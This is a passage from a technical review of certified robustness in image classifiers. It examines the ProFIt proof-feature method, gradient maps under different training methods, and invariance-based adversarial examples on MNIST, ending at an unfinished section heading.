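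The kept and candidate neurons together are sufficient to prove the margin at every step. They are sufficient at the start because the verifier has proved the margin with all the neurons. The procedure discards neurons only after the verifier confirms that the rest suffice, and moving neurons from one list to the other doesn't change the combined set. The final set is therefore sufficient.

The number of candidates halves each time, so a layer of d neurons needs at most ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1 of these calls, plus one at the start to compute the intervals. That is at most 12 calls for 1,000 neurons, and Banerjee and colleagues counted 9.9 on average for a PGD-trained MNIST network of that width. The later calls take less computation than the initial one because only the last layer has changed and the verifier can reuse its work on the others. On a graphics card, the whole extraction took half a second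 or less on average for each of the 11 networks they timed, the largest of which had seven layers and ten million parameters.

The halving has a price. ProFIt only ever tests sets that run from the top of the priority list down to some cut-off, so in effect it is a binary search for the cut-off. Any neuron that ranks above a needed one stays in the set, even if it is useless or harmful. Take four other neurons, with b equal to −0.1:

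| Neuron | Weight | Interval | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R | 1 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| T | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |

The full set of neurons proves a margin of 0.3. ProFIt tests P and Q, gets −0.3, and keeps both permanently. It then finds that adding R restores the proof, and returns P, Q and R. But P, the neuron with the highest priority, only lowers the margin, and Q alone would have given 0.7 and R alone 0.5.

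*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality for such searches. Binary search reaches only the weakest, in which there is at least one component whose removal breaks the result. The next grade requires that removing any single component breaks it. The set P, Q and R fails this test because the proof still holds, and improves, without P. Hadad and colleagues prove that removing components one at a time leaves a set from which no component or group of components can be removed, provided that adding components to a valid set never makes it invalid. Proof features do not meet this condition, since adding P to Q makes a valid proof fail.

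Banerjee and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the size of the set ProFIt returns. The limit is the width of the layer, minus the number of neurons with zero priority, minus the proved margin divided by the highest priority and rounded down. For the first example this gives 4 − 0 − 0 = 4, the full width of the layer. On a PGD-trained MNIST network with 1,000 neurons in the last hidden layer, at a radius of 0.02, they found that the limit averaged 218 neurons and the extracted sets averaged 5.6.

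The ranking therefore has to be tested by experiment. Banerjee and colleagues ran the same halving algorithm with two other rankings, one random and one based on the gradient of the verifier's output with respect to each proof feature. For the PGD-trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, the average sufficient set had 162 neurons with the random ranking, 36 with the gradient ranking and 3.3 with ProFIt's. When they instead kept a fixed number of neurons, between 2 and 20, and pruned the rest, ProFIt's ranking preserved more proofs than either alternative and kept the verifier's bound closer to its original value. So the priorities overstate the importance of individual neurons but still rank them usefully. The priorities are also fairly stable across verifiers. For every network tested, DeepZ and α-CROWN gave the same top neuron for at least 97% of the images on which both could prove robustness.

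### From a neuron to an image

Once ProFIt has a short list of neurons, each needs a picture. A verifier such as α-CROWN computes l and u through a chain of differentiable operations, so software can work out how the two ends would move if one pixel had slightly more room to vary. Writing εⱼ for the change allowed to pixel j, Banerjee and colleagues define the value of the map at that pixel as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial l}{\partial \varepsilon_j} + \frac{\partial u}{\partial \varepsilon_j}\right)$$

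which is the rate at which the midpoint of the interval moves as εⱼ grows.

Some verifiers use a general-purpose solver and have no such derivatives. For these, Banerjee and colleagues draw random images from the ball, compute the ordinary gradient of the neuron's output with respect to the pixels at each one, and average the gradients. The verifier affects this averaged map only through the ranking used to select the neuron.

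The two methods can give quite different maps. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + k), where k is a constant and each pixel may change by up to 0.1, then 2x₁ − x₂ + k can vary by up to 0.3 on either side of its central value.

| Input to the neuron | Interval of the neuron | Midpoint map (x₁, x₂) | Averaged gradient (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
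| −0.3 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 1, 0.5 | 1, −0.5 |

In the first row, the neuron is on throughout the ball. Widening the range of x₁ lowers the bottom of the interval as much as it raises the top, so the midpoint doesn't change and the map is blank, even though the neuron's output depends on both pixels. In the second row, the bottom stays at zero and only the top moves, so the map shows both pixels but not the sign of x₂'s effect.

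Taken literally, the midpoint formula measures how unevenly an interval grows, and it is zero for any neuron that is linear across the ball. Few neurons in a certified network switch on or off within the ball, so a map that followed the formula exactly would be faint whatever the neurons responded to. Such a map could make it look as if the network had discarded part of the object.

However, the formula can't fully explain what the maps showed. Banerjee and colleagues used averaged gradients in the first version, with 100 random images per map, and in a workshop version, with 500. Both times they described the same contrast as in the published paper, with the maps of certified networks missing some meaningful parts of the image.

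Most of the comparisons use only the map of the neuron with the highest priority. Priority ignores the sign of the weight, so this neuron may support the rival class, like P above. Its map would then show the pixels that count against the correct class. For a few images, Banerjee and colleagues also show maps for the entire sufficient set of four or five neurons.

### Where the method applies

ProFIt works only on images for which the verifier has found a proof, and only on networks small enough for the verifier to handle. It also needs a deterministic verifier. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority answer with high probability. It scales to much larger networks, but ProFIt can't use it because it doesn't compute an interval for each neuron.

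ProFIt also analyzes only the last hidden layer. Extending it to earlier layers would require a new definition of priority, because the simple formula assumes that the output is a weighted sum of those neurons. A neuron in an earlier layer affects the margin through other neurons that may switch on or off.

### What a sufficient set establishes

If ProFIt returns neuron 1, the network with all other neurons cut from its last layer provably keeps the correct class ahead of this rival everywhere in the ball. This is a stronger guarantee than a check on sampled images. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits, which are small parts of a network whose output stays close to that of the whole, and compared a search that checks sampled inputs with one that uses a verifier. On MNIST, only 19% of the circuits from the sampled search stayed close throughout the ball. The verified search took about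 ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for the sampled search, and its circuits averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6.

But the statement concerns the pruned network, and the full network may work differently. In the first example, the full network's margin is neuron 1's margin plus −h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.1h₄, a sum that can be anything from −0.4 to 0.7. Sufficiency requires only that the margin doesn't become negative, whereas the circuits of Hadad and colleagues must match the full network's output to within a set tolerance.

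A proof may have more than one sufficient set of neurons. If neurons Q and R are each sufficient alone, and Q responds to one stroke of a digit and R to another, either stroke could be taken as the basis of the proof, even though the network uses both. A stroke missing from the top neuron's map may still affect another neuron in the set, or one that ProFIt pruned because the proof didn't need it.

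Pruning also has a weakness that Hadad and colleagues raise for circuits in general. It sets neurons to zero, which is an arbitrary choice because a neuron may never output zero on real data. In the first example, neuron 1 stays between 1 and 1.5 on the whole ball. Suppose that neuron 4's output were always 50 higher, so that its interval ran from 50 to 52, and that b were −5.5 instead of −0.5. Every image in the ball would keep the same margin, but neuron 4's priority would rise from 0.2 to 5.2, the highest of the four, and ProFIt would return neurons 4 and 1. The map of the top proof feature would then show a neuron that can move the margin by only 0.2, while neuron 1 can move it by 1. Priority therefore mixes how much a neuron varies with how large its output is, and only the variation reflects how the network responds to changes in the pixels.

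*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) avoids pruning by defining sufficiency on the pixels. A set of pixels is sufficient if fixing them at their original values guarantees the same prediction however the other pixels vary within the radius. The resulting set is part of the image, so no gradient map is needed. To find a set from which no single pixel can be dropped, the standard procedure tries to free one pixel at a time and runs the verifier after each attempt. This takes 784 runs for an MNIST digit, compared with about ten for ProFIt. Bassan and colleagues reduce the time by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that any set sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original.

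However, this definition can't replace ProFIt at the radius where a robustness proof exists. If the prediction provably holds when every pixel varies, no pixel needs to be fixed, so the smallest sufficient set is empty. Learning anything from it about a digit certified at 0.1 would require raising the radius until the network is no longer robust.

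## What the proofs of differently trained networks rely on

Banerjee and colleagues used ProFIt to compare four kinds of training: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, certified training with CROWN-IBP, and COLT, which combines attacks with provable bounds. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the proofs for ordinary networks depended on background pixels as well as on the object. PGD training reduced the dependence on the background. CROWN-IBP training reduced it further, but the proofs also stopped depending on some parts of the object. The proofs for COLT networks seemed to depend on the object and not on the background. Banerjee and colleagues compared the gradient maps by eye and did not measure how much of each map lay on the object.

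### Networks, images and radii

The study used pretrained networks. The ordinary and PGD networks came from ERAN, a verification project, and the COLT and CROWN-IBP networks came from the code repositories for those methods. The main comparison therefore has only one network per method and dataset, so it can't show how much the maps would change with another random seed.

The eight networks have between 80,000 and 200,000 parameters, which makes them at most a fiftieth of the size of the network in CTBENCH. All have four layers except the PGD network for MNIST, which has five. That network also has 1,000 neurons in its last hidden layer, compared with 100 in the other three MNIST networks.

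For each network, Banerjee and colleagues ran the verifier α-CROWN on the first 500 test images at two radii, 0.02 and 0.1 for MNIST and 0.2/255 and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They left out the ordinary networks at the larger radii because those networks are not robust there. They could include all four kinds of network at the smaller radii, but these are far below the training radii, which the published paper gives as 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.2/255 is a fifth of one brightness step, so the ball around an image contains no other image that an 8-bit file could store. A proof at that radius shows little more than that the network classifies the image correctly and that its output doesn't change abruptly for nearby inputs.

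The training radius for MNIST is in doubt. Banerjee and colleagues gave it as 0.3 in the first version of their paper, from January 2023. In both versions, the PGD network has 1,000 neurons in its last hidden layer, and DeepZ, another verifier, proves robustness on 410 of 500 images for perturbations of up to 0.02 and on 163 for perturbations of up to 0.1. These matches suggest that the network is the same and that one of the two stated radii is wrong. If the training radius was 0.3, any robust network would have to ignore strokes fainter than 0.6, rather than 0.2. Robustness alone could then account for the loss of many grey pixels along the edges of a digit.

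### The maps for each kind of training

Each map shows which pixels affect the neuron with the highest priority in the proof. Banerjee and colleagues printed maps for images they call representative of the different classes.

For the ordinary networks, the top neuron responded to some parts of the object but also to several places in the background. The PGD networks' maps showed less background, and Banerjee and colleagues considered them closer to what a person would look at.

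The maps for the CROWN-IBP networks had almost no background but also lacked some of the object. Banerjee and colleagues are inconsistent about how much background remained. They write in the introduction that these proofs do not rely on any spurious parts of the input, but they write in the results that the top neuron filters out most of them. They do not state which parts of the objects were missing, or on how many images.

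The COLT maps left out the background but still highlighted the object, which Banerjee and colleagues call "the best of both worlds".

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that training methods that regularise a network more strongly for robustness make its proofs more selective. This fits the propagation tightness measurements by Mao, Müller and colleagues, in which COLT also falls between PGD and IBP, though much closer to PGD. But the two sets of results come from different networks, and Banerjee and colleagues did not measure tightness.

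The choice of neuron doesn't seem arbitrary. On a COLT network for MNIST, the maps became noisier further down the priority list, and the lowest-ranked neuron's map was blank. The maps also looked similar at larger radii, so the small test radii probably did not cause the contrast between the robust networks. The ordinary networks were not checked at larger radii.

### How many neurons a proof needs

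Banerjee and colleagues also counted the neurons in the sufficient set that ProFIt found for each proof. The table gives the average set size with ProFIt's ranking and with a random ranking. The counts leave out neurons whose interval is exactly zero.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Neurons in last hidden layer | Images proved, of 500 | Set size, random ranking | Set size, ProFIt | Proofs with 5 neurons or fewer |
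|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | Ordinary | 100 | 459 | 20.31 | 1.96 | 98% |
| | PGD | 1,000 | 415 | 93.29 | 6.02 | 76% |
| | COLT | 100 | 480 | 14.45 | 3.46 | 84% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 100 | 482 | 9.51 | 6.16 | 50% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 1,000 | 191 | 162.39 | 3.29 | 69% |
| | COLT | 100 | 281 | 29.57 | 3.16 | 85% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 100 | 473 | 10.09 | 6.23 | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2/255 | Ordinary | 100 | 277 | 30.36 | 11.12 | 46% |
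| | PGD | 100 | 298 | 31.22 | 9.74 | 58% |
| | COLT | 250 | 267 | 30.10 | 9.03 | 64% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 256 | 265 | 7.96 | 5.30 | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 100 | 173 | 39.57 | 6.19 | 71% |
| | COLT | 250 | 229 | 34.64 | 7.76 | 64% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 256 | 206 | 9.41 | 5.10 | 68% |

Proofs for networks with certified training don't always need fewer neurons than proofs for ordinarily trained networks, so certified training may not simply make networks rely on less. On CIFAR-10 at 0.2/255, proofs need an average of 5.30 neurons for CROWN-IBP networks and 11.12 for ordinarily trained ones. On MNIST at 0.02, they need 6.16 for CROWN-IBP networks and 1.96 for ordinarily trained ones.

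The number of neurons in each set doesn't follow the maps either. The ordinary network has the smallest sets on MNIST and the largest on CIFAR-10, yet Banerjee and colleagues describe its maps as partly spurious on both. The number of neurons doesn't determine how many pixels they respond to, since one neuron may respond to every pixel in the image while six others all respond to the same stroke.

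The count can depend on things other than the features a network uses, such as how many neurons are active. For the CROWN-IBP network on CIFAR-10, a random ranking does nearly as well as ProFIt's, which suggests that there are few neurons to choose from. The first version of the paper supports this with a theoretical limit on the size of a set, which is roughly the number of neurons that have any influence on the proof. At 0.2/255, this limit averaged 20 of 256 neurons for the CROWN-IBP network and 78 of 250 for the COLT network. Mao and colleagues list sparse activations among the general properties of certified networks, so a small set may reflect a mostly inactive layer instead of a simpler argument.

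A few images with very large sets also pull the averages up. In the first version, the average sizes on CIFAR-10 at 0.2/255 were 8.0 for PGD, 9.1 for COLT and 5.3 for CROWN-IBP, but the medians were 3, 4 and 3, so the three robust networks needed about the same number of neurons on a typical image.

The choice of network can matter more than the training method. For MNIST at 0.02, the first version reported an average of 7.37 for COLT, the largest of the four methods. The published version reports 3.46, the second smallest. Between the two versions, Banerjee and colleagues switched from DeepZ to α-CROWN, used the first 500 test images instead of a random selection, and used a COLT network with 100 neurons in its last hidden layer instead of 250.

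### What a map of one neuron leaves out

The neuron counts help in judging the maps, because most maps show only the top neuron. On MNIST, an ordinary network's proof has about two neurons and a CROWN-IBP proof has about six. One of the other neurons in the CROWN-IBP proof could therefore respond to a stroke missing from the map, and the network might still depend on the whole digit.

This can't be the full explanation. On CIFAR-10, the CROWN-IBP proofs use the fewest neurons, so a map of the top neuron should leave out more of the other networks' proofs than of the CROWN-IBP proofs. Yet Banerjee and colleagues report the same contrast there as on MNIST.

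Banerjee and colleagues print maps of whole sufficient sets and present them as support for the same conclusion. However, they don't combine the maps for each network or report whether the missing parts of the object reappear in lower-ranked neurons. Combining the maps would take almost no extra computation and would show whether a stroke is missing from the network's whole proof or only from its top neuron.

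### Other verifiers

Proof features depend on the verifier, but Banerjee and colleagues found that changing the verifier rarely changed which neurons were picked out. On the PGD and COLT networks for MNIST, they compared DeepZ, CROWN, α-CROWN and the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on 200 images at radius 0.02. For every pair of verifiers, the top neuron was the same in at least 99.4% of cases. They also drew the same conclusions from the maps made with CROWN and α-CROWN.

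The first version of the paper compared DeepZ with IBP, which has much looser bounds. The two still gave the same top neuron for at least 97.87% of the proofs in every network. The whole set matched less often, with a low of 82.05% for the COLT network on MNIST. These comparisons cover only images on which both verifiers could prove robustness. For the PGD networks, IBP could do so on 26.0% of the MNIST images and 10.2% of the CIFAR-10 images.

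Much of this agreement follows from the priority formula, which multiplies the top of a neuron's interval by a weight that is the same for every verifier. At a small radius the interval is also narrow, and any sound verifier's interval must contain the neuron's output on the original image, so its top is at least that output. Suppose neuron A has a weight of 2 and an output of 3, and neuron B a weight of 1.5 and an output of 2. Every sound verifier gives A a priority of at least 6. For a verifier to rank B above A, the top of B's interval would have to be above 4, more than twice B's output.

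The intervals widen as the radius grows, so verifiers should disagree more. On the CROWN-IBP network for MNIST, DeepZ and α-CROWN agreed on the top ten neurons in 95.9% of cases at radius 0.02 and 80.26% at 0.1. For COLT, agreement fell from 96.25% to 87.90%.

The check shows that the results are not specific to one verifier. It gives no evidence that the top neuron represents the proof well, because all the verifiers use the same ranking formula.

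### Networks of the same design

The networks in the main comparison differ in depth and width as well as in training. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST with networks of a single design, and the maps showed the same contrast between ordinary training, COLT and CROWN-IBP.

The test did not include PGD. This is a serious omission because the PGD network for MNIST differs most in design from the others, and because the comparison between PGD and CROWN-IBP is the one that bears on whether certified training loses features that adversarial training keeps. The test also doesn't cover CIFAR-10, where the last hidden layer has 100 neurons in the PGD network and 256 in the CROWN-IBP network. The evidence that CROWN-IBP differs from ordinary training is therefore firmer than the evidence that it differs from adversarial training.

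### Larger training radii and sparse maps

Banerjee and colleagues also varied the training radius. In PGD and COLT networks trained on MNIST at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, the top neuron's map left out more pixels at the larger radius. They took this as further evidence that stronger robust training makes proofs more selective.

PGD training has no provable bound in its loss, so a loose bound can't explain why the maps of PGD-trained networks lose pixels as the radius grows. A larger radius makes fainter strokes unusable for any robust network, so a difference in pixels between two maps isn't enough to show that interval bounds caused it.

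*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a further explanation for sparse maps. It attributes them to an implicit penalty on the sum of absolute values, which tends to set many values to exactly zero. The same kind of penalty appears explicitly in the worst-case margin of a linear network. In the paper's example with ResNet50 on ImageNet, the maps approached a sparse map as the training radius shrank, rather than returning to the noisy appearance of an ordinary network's map.

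A sparse map does not necessarily mean that a network has lost a meaningful feature. Suppose a bold stroke is three pixels wide and all three pixels always change together from one class to the other. In the linear network with ε = 0.3, each unit of weight adds 0.2 to the worst-case margin on any of these pixels, so spreading the weight over all three gives no larger margin than putting it all on one. A network that uses only one pixel still detects the stroke, but its map shows a thin line or a gap where a person sees a full stroke.

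A map with gaps could therefore come from a network that has stopped using the stroke or from one that relies on fewer of its pixels. Deleting the whole stroke and measuring how far the margin falls would distinguish the two cases. Banerjee and colleagues did not run such a test, although Shah and colleagues had already run a similar one, blanking out the uninformative patches in their images.

### Judging maps by eye

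Banerjee and colleagues describe some features as human-understandable, but they didn't ask anyone else to judge the maps. They chose the images, made the maps and interpreted them, knowing which training method had produced each one. They also don't report a score that another researcher could recompute.

A basic score would be easy to calculate on MNIST, where every pixel is known to be ink or background. It could measure the share of the map that lies on ink and the share of the ink that the map highlights. Both measures would have the same fault as the object rule, which counts the gaps in a 3 as background, but they could be averaged over hundreds of images.

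*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training typically makes gradient maps sparser and more stable when the input changes slightly, but that the maps can still change noticeably under perturbations that leave the prediction the same. A single map of a robust network may therefore look convincing without reliably explaining why the network gave its answer.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest using ProFIt to choose between networks with similar robustness. Without a score, the choice would depend on who looked at the maps and which images they saw.

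### Only the images that have proofs

On CIFAR-10 at 0.2/255, α-CROWN found no proof for the CROWN-IBP network on 235 of the 500 images, so ProFIt could not analyse them. If training removed a feature that the network needed for an image, the network would probably misclassify that image, and the comparison would exclude it. The maps show only images for which the remaining features were enough, so they may understate what certified training removes.

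The selection also affects comparisons between radii. For the PGD network on MNIST, the average set shrank from 6.02 neurons at radius 0.02 to 3.29 at 0.1, while the number of proved images fell from 415 to 191. The average most likely shrank because only the easier images were left. The CROWN-IBP network had nearly the same number of proofs at both radii, 482 and 473, and its average barely changed.

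The number of images proved robust is a poor guide to a network's actual robustness here. At a perturbation radius of 0.02 on MNIST, α-CROWN proved more images robust for the ordinary network than for the PGD network. The PGD network is larger and deeper, which makes its bounds looser, and adversarial training does little to tighten them.

### How the claim changed

Banerjee and colleagues softened their conclusions between 2023 and 2024. In their January 2023 abstract, they wrote without qualification that the proofs of certified networks filter out "even the semantically meaningful features". They called networks that combine adversarial and certified training "the most effective" at dropping spurious features and relying on understandable ones.

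The paper then won an outstanding paper award at a workshop on formal verification at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. According to the workshop abstract, certified networks lose meaningful features only "sometimes", and combined training strikes a balance. The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024 keeps "sometimes" and says combined training tends towards "the middle ground". It also adds that certified networks filter out more spurious features than adversarially trained networks do.

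"Most effective" and "middle ground" are different claims, and the following invented numbers show what each would predict. Suppose a digit has 100 ink pixels and a map highlights some pixels.

| Imagined map | Pixels highlighted | Of these, on ink | Share of map on ink | Share of ink highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 150 | 90 | 60% | 90% |
| Certified training | 40 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
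| Combined training, if "most effective" | 90 | 90 | 100% | 90% |
| Combined training, if "middle ground" | 81 | 65 | 80% | 65% |

If combined training were most effective, it would remove as much of the background as certified training and keep as much of the object as ordinary training. If it were a middle ground, it would remove less of the background and keep less of the object. Judging the maps by eye is not a reliable way to tell which is true.

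The results section's account of the four networks hardly changed across the three versions. All three report that CROWN-IBP maps miss some meaningful features and describe COLT as the best of both worlds. The first abstract therefore claimed more about certified training than its results supported, and the later abstracts corrected this. The published abstract is more cautious about combined training than the results section is. The caution seems justified, because the published version also includes maps for SABR, another combined method, and its MNIST map did not match what a person would look for.

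### A different use of certified training

The closest later work is Durand's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, which approaches the problem from the other direction by asking how to train networks whose predictions have short formal explanations. These explanations are the sufficient sets of pixels that Bassan and colleagues also compute, and they are empty when a network is robust to changes in every pixel.

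Durand avoids this with Feature Subset Certified Training, which enforces provable robustness only over selected subsets of the input features, so the network can still depend on the rest. Durand describes the method as a first step towards a better trade-off between accuracy and short explanations, and the thesis includes experiments on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. It doesn't repeat the comparison of the four kinds of training, so its results don't show whether the maps of Banerjee and colleagues are accurate. In Durand's method, the trainer chooses which pixels the network may ignore, whereas CROWN-IBP applies the same radius to the whole image and leaves the choice to the optimisation.

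## Certified robustness to changes that alter what an image shows

One way to test whether a network ignores part of an object is to alter the image until people see something else, then check whether the network's answer changes too. This is more direct than using a gradient map. Tramèr and colleagues ran this test on MNIST digits and included a network with certified training.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

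Tramèr and colleagues use the term "sensitivity-based" for the familiar kind of adversarial example, where the network changes its answer although a person would not. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a person would give a different answer after the image is changed, but the network's answer stays the same.

Write f(x) for the network's class and O(x) for the class that people assign. For an image x that the network classifies correctly and an altered image x* within the radius, the two definitions are

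$$\text{sensitivity: } f(x^*) \neq f(x) \qquad\qquad \text{invariance: } f(x^*) = f(x),\;\; O(x^*) \neq O(x)$$

The altered image's new label, O(x*), must be a real class, which excludes unreadable smudges. The change must also stay within the radius, because otherwise any ordinary 8 that the network mistakes for a 3 would count as an altered 3.

The definition of sensitivity leaves out human judgment because it assumes that no change within the radius alters what the image shows. A robustness certificate relies on the same assumption. If the ball around an image certified as a 3 contains another image that people read as an 8, the certificate proves that the network misclassifies the second image.

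### Why no radius avoids both

Suppose a person reads a certain 3 as an 8 when grey strokes of brightness 0.35 fill the gaps on its left side, but still reads it as a 3 when the whole black background is raised to 0.45. The filled-in digit is closer to the original in ℓ∞ distance, so any radius that covers the brightened 3 also covers the filled-in one. A network that is robust at radius 0.45 must therefore misclassify the filled-in digit as a 3. A network trained for a radius of 0.3 can classify the filled-in digit correctly, but its training objective does not require it to classify the brightened 3 correctly.

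Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. The argument above applies to any misaligned distance, not only ℓ∞. They replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same total size as that change to the original photograph. The noise was imperceptible.

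A better distance measure would solve the problem, but finding one that aligns perfectly with the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, one could label every new image correctly by keeping one example of each class and choosing the nearest.

### How often people changed their answer

To alter digits automatically, Tramèr and colleagues drew 100 random test images. For each one, they searched for a close match among training images of other classes, which they had rotated, shifted, sheared and resized. They then moved the test image's pixels towards the match as far as the radius allowed. This procedure uses no network, so the same altered digits can test any network. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

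Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

| Radius | Automated alterations that succeeded | Hand-made alterations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Careless reading can't explain these figures, since all evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits and over 90% agreed on the other two. A person with an image editor can turn most digits into another digit at a radius of 0.4, and about a quarter of them even at 0.3, the larger of the two radii usually used for MNIST.

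### The certified network

The certified network came from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, which introduced CROWN-IBP. They report a proven upper bound of 12.06% on its MNIST error rate at a radius of 0.4, or a certified accuracy of about 87.9%. Tramèr and colleagues give this accuracy as 87%.

The network gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automated digits at 0.4, but its labels matched people's on 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made digits, its labels matched people's on 12%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

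The CROWN-IBP network agreed with people on 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of those altered by hand. People relabelled 37% and 88% of these digits respectively, so a network that always repeated its original answer could score no higher.

The proof correctly shows that, for 87% of test images, the network gives the original label to every image in the ball. This doesn't mean the network is 87% accurate under attack, because the original label is wrong for many images in those balls.

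### Networks without a certificate

Adversarially trained networks fail in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues counted how often each network gave the new label on the automatically altered digits that people had relabelled, 21 at radius 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. Binary-ABS is a defence that doesn't train on interval bounds. At radius 0.4, CROWN-IBP gave the original label on 96 of all 100 digits, so it can have given the new label on at most four of the 37 relabelled ones.

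| Network | Agreement with people, radius 0.3 | Agreement with people, radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| PGD, trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |
| CROWN-IBP, certified at 0.4 | not reported | at most 11% |

All the networks do worse at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller alteration that still convinces people is less likely to change a network's answer. The sample is small, and the undefended network's 33% means it got seven of 21 digits right.

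Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with PGD at radii up to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people on relabelled digits, even when the changes to the digits exceeded that radius. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more, although nothing in its training required it to ignore changes that large. Resistance to attacks doesn't extend beyond the training radius in this way. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% accuracy under attack at 0.3 and 7% at 0.4.

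*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect with PGD at radius 0.3. It tested networks on the hand-made digits from the 2020 study and counted a network as correct when it matched the label people gave.

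| Training | Clean | Under PGD attack | On hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD and altered digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

For the network in the last row, Rauter and colleagues added 500 automatically altered digits, labelled by ten people, to each round of adversarial training. The network recovered more than half of the lost agreement with people, but its accuracy under attack fell by ten points. The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues instead retrained the ordinary network on altered digits that kept their original labels, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%.

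### Is the radius or the certificate to blame?

For altered images inside the ball, the radius causes the failure. Any network that is robust at radius 0.4 must give the same answer after every alteration up to that size, whether or not its robustness can be proved and however tight the training bounds were. Replacing IBP with an exact verifier would therefore not change the result. The certificate adds a separate risk that readers will take "the answer will not change" to mean "the answer will stay correct".

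The results for digits altered by more than the training radius suggest that training itself reduces agreement with people's labels. A network trained at 0.2 could have agreed with people on a digit altered by 0.3, but it did so less often than an undefended network. These networks were trained with PGD, so interval bounds can't be the cause here either. Measuring any additional effect of interval bounds would require training PGD and IBP networks at the same radius and testing them on the same altered digits. The table's figures for 0.4 come close to this comparison, but PGD agreed with people in only six of 37 cases and CROWN-IBP in at most four, which is too few to separate the methods. The PGD network was also trained at a smaller radius.

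Banerjee and colleagues give two training radii for their MNIST networks, one of which is 0.1. The human study has no figures for that radius, so it doesn't settle whether the radius explains the gaps in the networks' gradient maps.

### Overly-robust features

A network can be insensitive to changes that people find decisive and still classify 98% or 99% of ordinary test digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues explain this odd result with what they call overly-robust features, which predict the label in a dataset and remain even after changes that alter the true class. They illustrate the idea with a variant of Tsipras and colleagues' model of strong and weak features.

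In this model the true class z is +1 or −1, and a person determines it from the sign of one number, x₁ = z/2. Changing x₁ by just over 0.5 can therefore alter the true class. A second number, x₂, is also +1 or −1, but in the world at large it matches z perhaps only 50.5% of the time. People who build datasets leave out unusual examples, which can strengthen accidental correlations. Suppose x₂ matches z about 95% of the time in the resulting dataset.

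A classifier that looks only at x₂ then has about 95% accuracy, and no change of up to 0.99 can affect its answer, so by the usual measure it is an excellent robust classifier at that radius. But an attacker who moves x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true class without changing the classifier's answer, and can make the classifier wrong on every example. An ordinary classifier is not safe either, because the many weak features in the data make it fragile.

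Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a feature of this kind in MNIST. It predicts the class 8 fairly well there, though presumably poorly in handwriting generally, since people write with thick and thin pens. It is also robust at a radius of 0.4, because nearly all pixels are close to black or white and a change of 0.4 moves few of them past 0.5. But adding grey strokes of brightness 0.4 could turn a 3 into an 8 for a person without changing the count.

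An overly-robust feature is thus both robust and spurious. In the two-stroke example, a network trained with IBP lost a meaningful feature because the bounds were loose, whereas here a network loses one because a spurious feature is more robust. Any method that rewards robustness at too large a radius will favour the spurious feature. Training on MNIST doesn't correct this, because its digits are centred, straightened and nearly all in strong black and white. Tramèr and colleagues think that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might contain none of their altered digits.

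Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, is a partial remedy. In the model, giving x₂ random values would force the classifier to use x₁. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts each digit before changing its pixels, which weakens features that depend on exact position. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often on digits altered by 0.4. The networks also became harder to train as the radius grew, which would be expected if training now required answers that people consider wrong. At large radii, their labels still matched people's less often than an undefended network's did.

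### The reply that such radii are too large

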